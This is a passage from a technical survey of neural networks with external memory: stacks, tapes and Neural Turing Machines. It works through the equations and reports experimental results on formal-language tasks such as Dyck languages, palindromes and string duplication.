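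The same paper describes a List-RNN, whose memory is a list with a read/write head. Its controller can insert a value at the head, move one place left, or move one place right, and it again applies a weighted mixture of the three actions. Unlike a stack, a list lets the head move past a value without deleting it.

### Counting, memorising and adding

On the counting tasks, Joulin and Mikolov raised $n$ gradually during training but kept it below 20. The scores are the percentage of lengths up to $n = 60$ that the network got right.

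| Language | RNN | LSTM | List-RNN, 5 lists | Stack-RNN, 10 stacks | Stack-RNN with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 23.3 | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^nb^nc^nd^n$ | 13.3 | 68.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^nb^{2n}$ | 23.3 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$ | 33.3 | 100 | 100 | 43.3 | 100 |

The RNN never scored above 33.3%, the score a model gets by solving only the training lengths, and neither did the List-RNN on $a^nb^nc^n$. The LSTM's two weaker scores probably reflect its settings. Joulin and Mikolov expected the LSTM to reach 100% on all five tasks with a finer search, since it can count. The table therefore shows that a network can learn to count with a stack, though it can also do so without one.

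On $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$, rounding the controller's choices to all-or-nothing at test time raised the score from 43.3% to 100% without further training. The network had evidently learned the right rule, but blur from partial choices was causing errors on longer strings.

One trained network with two stacks shows how such a rule can look. On $a^nb^{2n}$ with $n = 6$, it must predict twelve *b*s and then an *a*. The first stack grows during the *a*s and shrinks during the *b*s, so it empties about halfway through the *b*s. Until then the second stack keeps growing. Near the start of the *b*s it pushes 0.56, a marker value learned in training, and then covers it with values near 0. Once the first stack is empty, the second starts popping, and 0.56 returns to the top at the twelfth *b*. The network then predicts *a* with probability 0.99.

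In the memorisation task, the network reads a string of 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign and must output the string in reverse, which requires more than counting. With 100 hidden units, the Stack-RNN and the List-RNN both generalised to longer strings, while the RNN and LSTM did not. The List-RNN was less stable than the Stack-RNN and overfitted more often, and Joulin and Mikolov suspected this was because it had more actions to choose from.

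For binary addition, the network reads a sum such as 101+1= and writes the answer, 110, with the lowest digit first, as 011 followed by a full stop. This order suits a stack because addition starts from the lowest digit, which is the last digit read and so the first one popped. One network that generalised stored the first number on stack 6 and the second on stack 3, recorded the second number's length on stack 4, and switched stack 5 between two values to hold the carry. Another stack tracked whether the network was reading the first number, reading the second or writing the answer. Training used sums whose two numbers had fewer than 20 digits in total, and testing used sums with up to 60. Results varied more between runs than on the other tasks because some runs overfitted.

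Stochastic gradient descent alone often failed on the harder tasks, so Joulin and Mikolov trained from several random initial weights and searched among the results. The stack brought no such gain on ordinary English text. The Stack-RNN had a perplexity of 118 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, which was better than the RNN's 129 but worse than the LSTM's 115. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between. The stacks had learned to hold a fading record of recent words and nothing resembling a parse of the sentence.

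### Push and pop by strength

Grefenstette and colleagues took a different route to a soft stack, one closer to that of Sun and colleagues. Each stored vector keeps its exact value and has a strength between 0 and 1. DuSell and Chiang (2020), in *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, compare the strengths to the thickness of the layers in a cake. At step $t$ the controller pushes a vector $V_t$ with strength $d_t$, after slicing an amount $u_t$ off the top:

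$$s_t[i] = \max\Big(0,\; s_{t-1}[i] - \max\big(0,\; u_t - \textstyle\sum_{j>i} s_{t-1}[j]\big)\Big), \qquad s_t[t] = d_t.$$

The inner maximum is whatever is left of the cut after it has gone through all the layers above $i$. To read, the network takes the top slice of total thickness 1 and averages the vectors in it by their share:

$$r_t = \sum_i \min\Big(s_t[i],\; \max\big(0,\; 1 - \textstyle\sum_{j>i} s_t[j]\big)\Big)\,V_i.$$

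For example, let a vector $x$ with strength 1 lie under a vector $y$ with strength 0.7. The controller pops 0.9 and pushes $z$ with strength 0.5. The pop removes all of $y$ and 0.2 of $x$, so $x$ keeps 0.8. The top slice of thickness 1 now contains 0.5 of $z$ and 0.5 of $x$, so the reading is the average of $z$ and $x$.

Blur affects the strengths, while the vectors stay separate in storage. If the controller pushes a vector with strength 1 and pops with strength only 0.9, a strength of 0.1 stays on top and contaminates the next reading. A later, cleaner pop can still recover $x$ exactly, whereas the 1 that fell to 0.73 in the Stack-RNN example cannot be recovered.

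The minimum and maximum functions make training harder. If the layers above an item already add up to 1, the item doesn't contribute to the reading, so its gradient from that reading is zero. Grefenstette and colleagues found that the initial weights could decide whether a network learned an algorithm at all. Hao and colleagues later reported that networks with this stack were harder to train than plain LSTMs, got trapped in local optima and needed random restarts. Their networks behaved like stack machines on several simple tasks but scored no better than LSTMs, and they did not fully adopt a stack strategy on Dyck-2. The near-perfect reversal that Grefenstette and colleagues reported is therefore evidence of what this design can learn in a good run, but probably not of how it typically performs.

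### Two, three and six kinds of bracket

Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, counted both successful and unsuccessful runs. They changed the Stack-RNN so that the controller reads only the top cell and uses tanh instead of the sigmoid, and they added the same stack to an LSTM. After each symbol, the network had to predict every symbol that could come next. On Dyck-2, both opening brackets are always possible, along with at most one closing bracket, the one that matches the top of the stack. A string counted as correct only if the network made no mistakes on it.

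The networks for Dyck-2 and Dyck-3 had eight hidden units and trained on 5,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The networks for Dyck-6 had 12 hidden units, five numbers in each stack cell instead of one, and 15,000 training strings. All test strings were 52 to 100 symbols long. Each entry gives the best, median and worst accuracy of ten runs, in per cent.

| Network | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
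| LSTM without a stack | 4.1 / 1.0 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 / 0 |
| Stack-RNN, 2015 design | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 91.3 / 0 | 100 / 99.99 / 97.6 |
| Stack-RNN, 2019 design | 100 / 100 / 99.96 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 99.99 / 99.3 |
| LSTM with a stack | 100 / 98.3 / 2.8 | 99.9 / 61.5 / 0 | 100 / 99.2 / 91.1 |

Most runs scored close to either 0% or 100%. The 2015 design averaged 70% on Dyck-2, with a median of 100% and a worst run of 0%, consistent with seven perfect runs and three complete failures. Using an LSTM as the controller, which adds its own memory, gave worse results than the simple controller on all three languages.

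Dyck-6 looks easier than Dyck-3 because of the larger cells. With one number per cell, no network got above 60.4% on Dyck-6. A single number has to represent six kinds of bracket by six different values, and a little blur makes neighbouring values hard to tell apart. With five numbers, the brackets' representations can be much further apart. The change in hidden units may also account for some of the gain.

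The test strings are at most twice the training length, so it is unclear whether these networks would work on much longer ones. El-Naggar and colleagues' LSTMs counted brackets almost perfectly in that range but failed on every string of 1,000 symbols. In *Recognizing Long Grammatical Sequences using Recurrent Networks (2020)*, an improved stack network kept its memory on slightly longer strings, of up to 160 symbols.

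Suzgun and colleagues also found that a small change in a task's symbols could keep most networks from learning it, even with a stack. In one task the network read a string of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s, a marker, and then the reversed string in different letters, as in *abc#zyx*. When each memory cell held one number, about six of the ten Stack-RNN runs mastered it. When the second half used the same letters, as in *abc#cba*, only 3 of 90 runs across all their memory designs succeeded. The same push-and-pop program solves both tasks, but an *x* always means pop, whereas an *a* means push before the marker and pop after it. They suspected that the shared letters led training into bad local minima. When each cell held five numbers, the networks learned the second task almost perfectly too.

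### Keeping every possible stack

Each stack described so far holds only one version of its contents, though that version may be blurred. This is enough if the input always determines when to push and when to pop. It doesn't in a palindrome with no marker at the midpoint, such as 0110, because after 011 the last 1 may belong to the first half or start the second. A nondeterministic pushdown automaton follows both possibilities.

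| Symbol read | Possible stacks, top first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 110 if still in the first half; 0 if the second half has begun |
| 0 | 0110 if still in the first half; empty if the palindrome is complete |

DuSell and Chiang built a differentiable stack that keeps the whole set. The controller gives a weight to each possible move of a small pushdown automaton, which has its own states and its own few stack symbols. The weight $\psi(\pi)$ of a history $\pi$ is the product of the weights of its moves. In the version of their 2021 paper, what the controller gets back is the share of the total weight that belongs to each state $q$ and top symbol $y$:

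$$r_t[q,y] = \frac{\sum_{\pi \text{ ending in } q \text{ with } y \text{ on top}} \psi(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi} \psi(\pi)}.$$

Suppose the controller weights the push at the third symbol of 0110 by 0.6 and the pop by 0.4. The reading then assigns 0.6 to "first half, 1 on top" and 0.4 to "second half, 0 on top". A Stack-RNN with the same probabilities would have 0.6 in its top cell and 0.2 in the next, which is the weighted average of a stored 1 and the −1 of an empty cell. No later action can separate the two stacks.

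The number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the string. DuSell and Chiang avoided listing them by adapting an algorithm that Bernard Lang published in 1974. Many histories share most of their stacks, and every stack is one symbol on top of a shorter stack, so the algorithm stores a graph whose edges are single stack symbols and whose paths are complete stacks. Each edge links two positions in the string, so memory grows with the square of the length. A pop combines three positions, so time grows with the cube. Time also grows steeply with the number of states and stack symbols, which is why these automata have only two or three of each in most experiments.

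In *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Differentiable Nondeterministic Stacks*, DuSell and Chiang (2021) timed the designs on palindromes with a marker. One pass through the training data took 51 seconds for an LSTM, 169 for the averaging stack of Joulin and Mikolov, 801 for the strength stack and about 1,000 for the nondeterministic stack. The nondeterministic networks needed GPUs to reach that time, while the others ran on CPUs.

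The nondeterministic stack gives training a better signal because it follows every possible sequence of actions, so the correct one always has some weight and receives some gradient. A deterministic stack learns only from the one sequence it happened to follow. In the 2020 version the gradient could still be tiny, because the weights were probabilities and the product of many probabilities is small. On palindromes, the network first learned to predict the symbols next to the middle marker, then gradually those farther away, which depend on more correct actions in a row. The 2021 version lets the weights be any positive numbers and normalises only when it reads from the stack, and it learned the correct actions at every position almost at once. It also gives the controller the automaton's state, which the 2020 version had hidden and without which the controller cannot tell how likely it is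 that the second half has begun.

### Results on ambiguous languages

DuSell and Chiang trained each network on 10,000 strings of 40 to 80 symbols from each of five context-free languages, using an LSTM with 20 hidden units as the controller. Two of the languages, palindromes with a marked centre and Dyck-2, are deterministic. Two more consist of palindromes without a marker, and in one of these a long run of identical symbols in the middle makes every position in the run look like a possible centre. The last is Greibach's "hardest" context-free language, which hides the pieces of a Dyck-2 string among decoy brackets, so a machine has to guess which pieces are genuine. An efficient parser for this language could be used to build one for any other context-free language.

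Accuracy is a poor measure here because even a perfect model cannot predict many of the symbols. The experimenters instead measured each network's cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each symbol, and subtracted the value for the true distribution, so a perfect network would score zero. The 2021 network came within 0.05 of zero on all five languages. A gap of 0.05 per symbol is small, but over 80 symbols it means that the network gives the string about one fiftieth of its true probability.

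All the stack networks solved the two deterministic languages at the training lengths. The nondeterministic design did clearly better than the others on the remaining three. Its 2020 version had done worse than the averaging stack on the padded palindromes, and giving the controller the automaton's state closed that gap.

The ranking changed on longer strings. The test strings had up to 100 symbols, only a quarter more than the longest in training, and the nondeterministic networks did not generalise well to the unseen lengths on palindromes with a marker. In 2020, DuSell and Chiang had already seen simpler stacks overtake theirs on longer strings, and concluded that their network fitted the training distribution more tightly. So a network whose memory can represent every context-free language, and which learns more reliably within the training range, can still generalise worse to longer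 strings.

### Beyond context-free languages

A network whose controller can see a set of stack histories can recognise more languages than a pushdown automaton can. DuSell and Chiang (2022), in *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*, prove that their network can recognise every context-free language, taking one step per symbol plus one for the end of the string. They also prove that it can recognise any intersection of several context-free languages, meaning the set of strings that belong to all of them.

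The language $a^nb^nc^n$, for example, contains the strings of *a*s, then *b*s, then *c*s, with equal numbers of each. One pushdown automaton can check that there are as many *a*s as *b*s, and another that there are as many *b*s as *c*s, but no single one can check both. A nondeterministic automaton could run the two checks as separate histories, but it would accept if either succeeded. The network's controller reads the weights of both histories, so it can require both to succeed. The proof needs some weights to be exactly zero, which a trained network can only approach.

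The networks were again trained on strings of 40 to 80 symbols. On $w\#w^R\#w$, where $w^R$ is $w$ reversed, a network with three averaging stacks and the nondeterministic one both reached the optimal cross-entropy, though the nondeterministic one again did poorly on unseen lengths. While a machine with several stacks reads the reversed copy, it can pop the symbols from one stack and push them onto another, so that the last copy comes off the second stack in the right order. $w\#w$ leaves no time for this transfer, and only the nondeterministic network learned it. No stack network learned $ww$, which has no marker.

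The networks also stored more information than their few stack symbols seemed to allow. DuSell and Chiang gave an automaton two states and three stack symbols and trained it on $w\#w^R$ over alphabets of up to 200 symbols. An exact automaton of that size could not remember such strings, since there are far more of them than there are stacks built from three symbols. Yet the network learned the task more reliably than networks whose stacks hold vectors. Its stack reading consists of six numbers, one for each pair of state and stack symbol. With 40 input symbols, the readings formed clusters, one per symbol, because the network encoded each symbol in the relative weights of the automaton's possible histories. These weights are continuous, much like the fractions whose digits store Siegelmann and Sontag's stack, so the counting argument for exact automata does not apply.

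The trick worked less well on Dyck languages with many kinds of bracket, where stacks of vectors did better. The same paper therefore adds a vector to each discrete symbol. This combination scored best on the Dyck languages and reached a perplexity of 120.1 on the Penn Treebank, against 125.9 for the LSTM and 120.7 for the better of two averaging stacks. The gain over the averaging stack, which needs much less computation, is slight. In the 2021 experiments, lower perplexity did not go with better scores on a set of tests of English syntax, and none of the stack networks stood out on those tests.

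### Stacks and sentence structure

*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) tests syntax more directly, using new examples that differ from the training examples in structure rather than length. The network must turn a statement into a question, such as "the dog has slept" into "has the dog slept?". Two rules produce this question. One moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. For "the dog that can swim has slept", the first rule gives "has the dog that can swim slept?" and the second gives the ungrammatical "can the dog that swim has slept?". Every training question was consistent with both rules, but the two rules give different questions for the test sentences.

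The networks all had about 200,000 weights and trained on 100,000 examples. The best one was a Transformer, a network that looks back over its whole input at every step, with a nondeterministic stack in one of its layers. It gave the whole correct question an average probability of 32%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across five runs, compared with 0.5% for a plain Transformer and 4% for one with an averaging stack. The difference was smaller for the first word alone. The correct verb came first 73% of the time with the nondeterministic stack and 65% without, a gap well within the variation between runs. The stack seems to have helped mostly with the words after the first.

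Results on other tasks were mixed. For German questions, the network with the stack always chose the right first word but rarely got the whole sentence right. When changing verbs from past to present, it was still slightly more likely to make each verb agree with the nearest noun than with the subject. When turning active sentences into passive ones, no network got whole sentences right in the new structure.

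The simple RNNs and LSTMs were too inaccurate for a comparison. On English questions, the plain RNN was correct 47% of the time even on test sentences like those in training, and adding a stack reduced this to between 1% and 3%. The LSTMs ranged from 0.2% to 12%. DuSell and Cotterell attribute the low accuracy to the fixed size of the hidden state, which has to carry the sentence from input to output. A stack helps little because most of the question repeats the statement's words in their original order, and a stack returns them in reverse.

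## The tape

A machine with one stack cannot copy a long string, because it has to pop the later symbols to reach the first. On a tape, a read/write head can pass over a cell without changing it, so the machine can return to the first symbol and keep the rest.

Moving the head from the last of 500 symbols back to the first takes 499 moves, and the machine has nothing to output until it gets there. A recurrent network that takes one step per symbol and has to answer as soon as the input ends has no time for these moves. The designer of a tape network therefore has to decide how far the head can move in one step and how many extra steps the network gets before it must answer.

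### The Baby-NTM

Suzgun and colleagues tested a small tape network, the Baby-NTM, alongside their stacks. It simplifies the Neural Turing Machine, whose controller can read and write anywhere in its memory at every step. The Baby-NTM always reads and writes the first cell, and its controller brings other cells there by shifting the whole memory. The memory has a fixed size, which in the experiments was 104 cells, slightly more than the 100 symbols of the longest test strings.

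The controller chooses among five operations.

| Operation | Memory *a b c d e* becomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| rotate-right | *e a b c d* | The last value comes round to the front |
| rotate-left | *b c d e a* | The first value goes round to the back |
| no-op | *a b c d e* | Nothing moves |
| pop-right | 0 *a b c d* | The last value disappears and the first cell is empty |
| pop-left | *b c d e* 0 | The first value disappears |

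Each operation is a matrix that multiplies the memory, written as a column of numbers. For a memory of three cells, the two rotations and no-op are

$$\text{rotate-right} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{rotate-left} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{no-op} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each pop is the matching rotation with one 1 removed, so that the value which would have gone round the ring vanishes:

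$$\text{pop-right} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{pop-left} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A softmax gives the operations $O_1, \dots, O_5$ weights $a_t^{(1)}, \dots, a_t^{(5)}$ that add up to 1. The network applies the weighted mixture and then adds a new value $n_t$, between 0 and 1, to the first cell:

$$M_t = \sum_{i=1}^{5} a_t^{(i)}\, O_i\, M_{t-1}, \qquad M_t[0] \to M_t[0] + n_t.$$

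At the next step the first cell feeds into the hidden state, as the top of the stack does in the Stack-RNN.

The network adds the new value to the first cell instead of overwriting it, so it can store the value unchanged only if that cell is empty. Pop-right leaves the first cell empty, so pop-right followed by the addition works as a push. Pop-left works as a pop if $n_t$ is close to 0.

Unlike a stack, the tape can rotate its memory. Suppose the network has pushed *abcd*, so that the memory starts *d c b a* and the rest is empty. Three rotations to the left bring *a* to the front and send *d*, *c* and *b* to the far end. Rotations to the right then bring back *b*, *c* and *d* in that order. But with soft operations, every rotation blurs the whole memory. If the controller puts 0.9 on rotate-right and 0.1 on no-op, after ten steps only 35% of each value is in the cell where ten exact rotations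 would have put it.

Suzgun and colleagues trained and tested the Baby-NTM on the same string lengths they used for their stack networks. The table gives the median and mean accuracy of ten runs, in per cent, with the 2019 design of the Stack-RNN for comparison.

| Task | Stack-RNN | Baby-NTM |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 100 / 99.99 | 99.9 / 68.7 |
| Dyck-3 | 100 / 80.0 | 23.4 / 44.5 |
| Dyck-6, five numbers per cell | 99.99 / 99.9 | 99.97 / 99.9 |
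| Marked palindromes, second half in other letters | 100 / 60.0 | 66.6 / 53.3 |
| String reversal | 100 / 76.7 | 100 / 86.7 |

At its best, the Baby-NTM matched the Stack-RNN, reaching 100% on every task in the table. With one number per cell, it reached 100% less often than the Stack-RNN on Dyck-2 and Dyck-3, and somewhat more often on reversal. Wider cells helped the Baby-NTM more than the other memory networks. Training can go wrong in more ways with the Baby-NTM's five operations than with the Stack-RNN's two. Suzgun and colleagues expected that pushing the controller toward choosing a single operation would help, but the results were mixed. Adding random noise to the softmax to imitate such a choice raised the Baby-NTM's mean on Dyck-2 to 86.9% but lowered its mean on Dyck-6 to 63.5%.

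A stack is enough for all of these tasks, and the Baby-NTM learned to use its memory as one. In a network trained on Dyck-2, the controller used rotate-right for an opening round bracket, pop-right for an opening square bracket and pop-left for either closing bracket. While the far end of the ring is empty, rotate-right also brings an empty cell to the front, so it pushes as pop-right does. The network also kept a marker of about 0.45 in memory, which it used to detect when no brackets were open. The results provide little evidence about whether a network can learn to go back to an old symbol while keeping the newer ones, because nothing in the training required it.

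### The Tape-RNN

Delétang and colleagues included tasks that do require a tape, such as writing a string out twice. They based their Tape-RNN on the Baby-NTM. The Tape-RNN's controller is a simple RNN with 256 units that reads only the cell under the head, and each cell holds eight numbers. During training the tape had 80 cells, just enough for two copies of the longest string, which had 40 symbols.

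| Action | Writes at the head? | Head then moves |
|---|---|---|
| write-left | Yes | One cell left |
| write-right | Yes | One cell right |
| write-stay | Yes | Nowhere |
| jump-left | No | $\ell$ cells left |
| jump-right | No | $\ell$ cells right |

Here $\ell$ is the length of the input string, so the jump covers 4 cells for a 4-symbol string and 500 cells for a 500-symbol string.

The paper's appendix describes the update in words: the controller performs a linear combination of the five actions, with weights from a softmax. In symbols, let $m_t[i]$ be the cell $i$ places to the right of the head, let $v_t$ be the value to write, and let $m'$ be the tape just after writing, which equals $m_{t-1}$ except that $m'[0] = v_t$. The combination is then

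$$m_t[i] = a_{WL}\,m'[i-1] + a_{WR}\,m'[i+1] + a_{WS}\,m'[i] + a_{JL}\,m_{t-1}[i-\ell] + a_{JR}\,m_{t-1}[i+\ell].$$

The initials stand for the five actions. The term for write-right contains $i+1$ because, when the head moves one cell to the right, the cell that was to its right becomes the cell under it.

Every action except the jumps writes to the tape, so when the controller moves the head one cell at a time, it must write back each symbol it wants to keep.

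After the input, the network receives a number of computing steps, each marked by a special blank symbol, in which it can work on the tape without producing output. A second kind of blank then marks the steps in which it outputs the answer, one symbol at a time. Delétang and colleagues tried 0, $\ell$ and $2\ell$ computing steps, and either one tape or four. With three learning rates and ten random starts, that made 180 Tape-RNNs for each task, against 30 Stack-RNNs. The score came from the best network of each type, so the Tape-RNN had six times as many chances to find a solution.

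### Duplicating *aaba*

The best Tape-RNN scored 100% on duplicating strings longer than those in training, and the average over random starts was 90%. To see how a network did it, Delétang and colleagues recorded its actions and tape on the string *aaba*, for which the answer is *aabaaaba*. With $\ell = 4$, the network took four steps to read the string, eight to compute and eight to answer.

Up to step 5, the network used write-left, which stored the string from right to left. At step 6 it mixed jump-right with write-stay, which produced a second copy of the string in a single step. At step 7 it used jump-right to return to where it had started. It then idled with write-stay until the first answer step, when it began reading out the result with write-left.

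The mixture at step 6 is surprising, but the update rule shows why it works. The table traces a slightly simplified version, with exactly one write per symbol and equal weights on the two actions. Bold marks the head's position, and a dot marks an empty cell.

| Stage | Action | Tape from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | write-left, four times | **·** *a b a a* |
| Copying | half jump-right, half write-stay | *a b a* **a** *a b a a* |
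| Returning | jump-right | *a b a a a b a* **a** |
| Waiting | write-stay | *a b a a a b a* **a** |
| Answering | write-left, eight times | Output: *a a b a a a b a* |

Under write-stay, the stored string occupies the four cells to the right of the head. Under jump-right, the head lands on the first symbol, so the string occupies the cell under the head and the three to its left. The network lines up these two tapes at the head and averages them cell by cell. The two copies of the string do not overlap, so the average contains both, end to end, with their values halved. If the network stores *a* as 1 and *b* as −1, the copies contain 0.5 and −0.5, which the controller can easily tell apart.

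An exact machine could not do this, because it would have to either jump or stay. A Turing machine with one tape makes a second copy by carrying the symbols across one at a time, which takes roughly $2\ell^2$ moves, or 3,200 for a string of 40 symbols. The network made the copy in a single step with a soft operation, although such operations usually cause errors. It needs this step only once per string, so the step adds no more blur to a long string than to a short one.

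The second copy is also useful because the network must output one symbol on each of $2\ell$ successive steps, which leaves no free step for returning to the start after the first copy. With two copies end to end, the head can keep moving left. Write-left overwrites each symbol after the network has read it, but by then the network no longer needs it.

### A jump of exactly the right length

The program uses the jump twice. The first jump puts the second copy directly beside the original, and the second returns the head to the first symbol. Both need a distance of exactly $\ell$, the only quantity in the program that changes with the length of the string, and the designers built it into the action. Whether the string has four symbols or 500, the controller writes while symbols arrive, mixes once, jumps once, waits, and reads.

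Without the jumps, the network would have to move back one cell at a time and recognise the start, for example by a marker. It could do this during the computing steps, but blur would build up with each move. If each move had a weight of 0.99, with 0.01 on staying put, only 37% of a stored value would be in the right place after 100 moves, and less than 1% after 500. One jump with the same weight leaves 99% in the right place, however long the input is.

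Delétang and colleagues say that the computing steps let the network work on its memory without having to produce output, but they don't explain their choice of jump distance. The choice matters, because their tape did much worse on a task that called for a different distance. In that task, which appeared in an earlier version of the paper, the network had to find a hidden symbol in a palindrome. Moving the head by half the length of the string helps here, but takes $\ell/2$ single moves. The best Tape-RNN scored 67%, where guessing gives 50%. Delétang and colleagues suggest that with so few kinds of action, the right sequence becomes long and hard to find.

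The paper cautiously describes the duplication program as "indicative of" the rule that generates the data, and finds the Tape-RNN harder to interpret than the RNN or the Stack-RNN. Trained only on strings and their duplicates, the network learned when to write, when to jump and how to make a second copy by mixing two actions. It did not learn to measure the string or find its way back to the start, because one of its actions already moved the head by the length of the string. Saying that a network with a tape learned to copy therefore overstates the result.

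Another way to bring the head back is to let the controller reset it to a fixed position. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) train a controller that moves several counters, which they call clocks. The controller can move a clock by up to two places or reset it to zero. It cannot read the clock's value, only what it recorded the last time the clock had that value. He and Wu prove that a clock with no upper limit is equivalent to a tape whose head position is the clock's value.

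After training on strings of up to 40 symbols, their machines duplicated strings of up to 500. In each machine, a clock returned to zero at the first answer step and then ran forward over the stored string. Zero is the same place for every string, so this move needs no information about the length. The designers built in this move too. He and Wu attribute the success on longer strings to what the controller receives as input. A Turing machine's next step depends on its state and the symbol under its head, not on the head's position, so one finite table of rules works for a tape of any length. The Tape-RNN's controller also reads only its current cell. The string's length sets how far the head jumps, but the controller never receives the length as a number, so a longer string does not give it a value outside its training range.

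## The Neural Turing Machine and its successors

The Tape-RNN can move its head only by one cell or by the length of the input. The Neural Turing Machine (NTM), the older design that the Baby-NTM simplifies, can also move a head to a cell by searching for its contents. This lets it return to the start of a stored string without knowing the string's length, as long as it can recognise the first cell.

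Graves and colleagues attached the memory to either an LSTM controller or a feedforward one, which keeps no hidden state from one step to the next. The memory in their experiments had 128 cells of 20 numbers each, and more cells would not add trained weights. The comparison with Turing's machine is loose. *Neural Computers* (2026) notes that any particular NTM has a fixed memory and finite precision, so it cannot be Turing-complete.

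### One step of the machine

At each step the controller receives the current input and what the read heads returned at the previous step. It produces an output and, for each head, a set of numbers that determine where the head points. The position of a head is a weighting $w_t$, a list of $N$ non-negative numbers, one per cell, that add up to 1. A head that pointed at a single cell would have a 1 on that cell and 0 everywhere else. The NTM computes each new weighting in four stages.

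The first stage searches by content. The controller produces a key $k_t$, which is a vector as wide as a cell, and a key strength $\beta_t$. The head compares the key with every row $M_t(i)$ of the memory:

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_t\,K[k_t, M_t(i)]\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta_t\,K[k_t, M_t(j)]\big)}, \qquad K[u,v] = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

$K$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose one of the 128 cells matches the key exactly and the other 127 have a similarity of 0. With $\beta_t = 5$, the matching cell gets a weight of only 0.54, because the small weights on the other cells add up. With $\beta_t = 10$, it gets 0.994.

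The second stage mixes the result of the search with the head's previous position, using a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$w^g_t = g_t\,w^c_t + (1-g_t)\,w_{t-1}.$$

A gate of 1 sends the head to the cell that the search found, and a gate of 0 leaves it where it was.

The third stage moves the head. The controller gives a weight $s_t$ to each allowed shift, such as −1, 0 and 1, and the head carries out all of them in proportion:

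$$\tilde w_t(i) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} w^g_t(j)\,s_t(i-j).$$

This operation is a circular convolution. The positions wrap around, so the cell after the last one is the first.

The fourth stage sharpens the weighting with an exponent $\gamma_t \geq 1$:

$$w_t(i) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\tilde w_t(i)^{\gamma_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \tilde w_t(k)^{\gamma_t}.$$

Raising the weights to a power above 1 shrinks the small ones much more than the large ones, and dividing by their sum $Z_t$ makes them add up to 1 again.

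When the gate is open, the head goes to the cell that matches the key if there is no shift, and to the next cell if the shift is 1. This lets a controller find the start of a block and then step inside it. When the gate is closed, the head moves along the memory regardless of what the cells contain.

Each read head returns the average of the cells, weighted by its position, and each write head erases before it adds:

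$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\,M_t(i), \qquad M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w_t(i)\,e_t] + w_t(i)\,a_t.$$

The controller supplies the erase vector $e_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, and the add vector $a_t$. The product with $e_t$ is elementwise. For example, if a cell holds (1, 0), the head's weight on it is 0.97, $e_t = (1, 1)$ and $a_t = (0, 1)$, then the erasure leaves (0.03, 0) and the addition gives (0.03, 0.97). The NTM can therefore replace an old value, whereas the Baby-NTM can only add to it.

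### Blur in the head's position

Graves and colleagues illustrate the blur with shift weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for shifts of −1, 0 and 1. The table shows a head that starts with all its weight on one cell.

| Stage | Two cells left | One left | Starting cell | One right | Two right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one shift | 0 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After two shifts, no sharpening | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
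| After one shift, sharpened with $\gamma = 2$ | 0 | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0 |

After two shifts, the weight on the starting cell is $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$, since the head can stay put twice or move one cell to either side and come back. Ten such shifts without sharpening would leave 0.29 on the starting cell. Sharpening with an exponent of 2 after the first shift raises the weight there from 0.80 to $0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97$. If the head sharpens this way after every shift, the weight settles at about 0.96.

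This is an advantage over the Baby-NTM, where ten rotations with 0.9 on moving and 0.1 on staying left only 35% of each value in the right place. An NTM head with the same two weights and an exponent of 2 keeps 0.98 on the right cell. The NTM also moves only the head, not the stored values, so blur affects them only when the head writes. Sharpening increases the largest weight relative to the others, so it doesn't help if the controller splits its shift evenly between moving and staying, because squaring two equal weights leaves them equal.

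### The first experiments

Graves and colleagues compared the NTM with a three-layer LSTM that had no external memory. The LSTM was far larger, with about 1.35 million weights for the copying task, compared with about 17,000 for the NTM with a feedforward controller. On sequences of the lengths used in training, the NTM learned faster on every task. The table gives the results on longer inputs.

| Task | Training range | Longer test | NTM | LSTM |
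|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1–20 vectors | Up to 120 vectors | Very few mistakes up to 50, one serious slip at 120 | Fails beyond 20 |
| Repeat copy | 1–10 vectors, 1–10 repeats | Twice the length, or twice the repeats | Longer strings nearly perfect, end marker wrong past about ten repeats | Fails both |
| Associative recall | 2–6 items | 12 items and more | Nearly perfect at 12 | Much worse |
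| Priority sort | 20 vectors | None | – | – |

For copying, the network read a string of random eight-bit vectors and a delimiter, then had to output the string without further input. From the positions of the heads and the contents of the memory, Graves and colleagues reconstructed the program that the network had learned:

1. Move the head to a starting cell.
2. For each input vector, write it under the head and move the head on by one cell.
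3. At the delimiter, send the head back to the starting cell.
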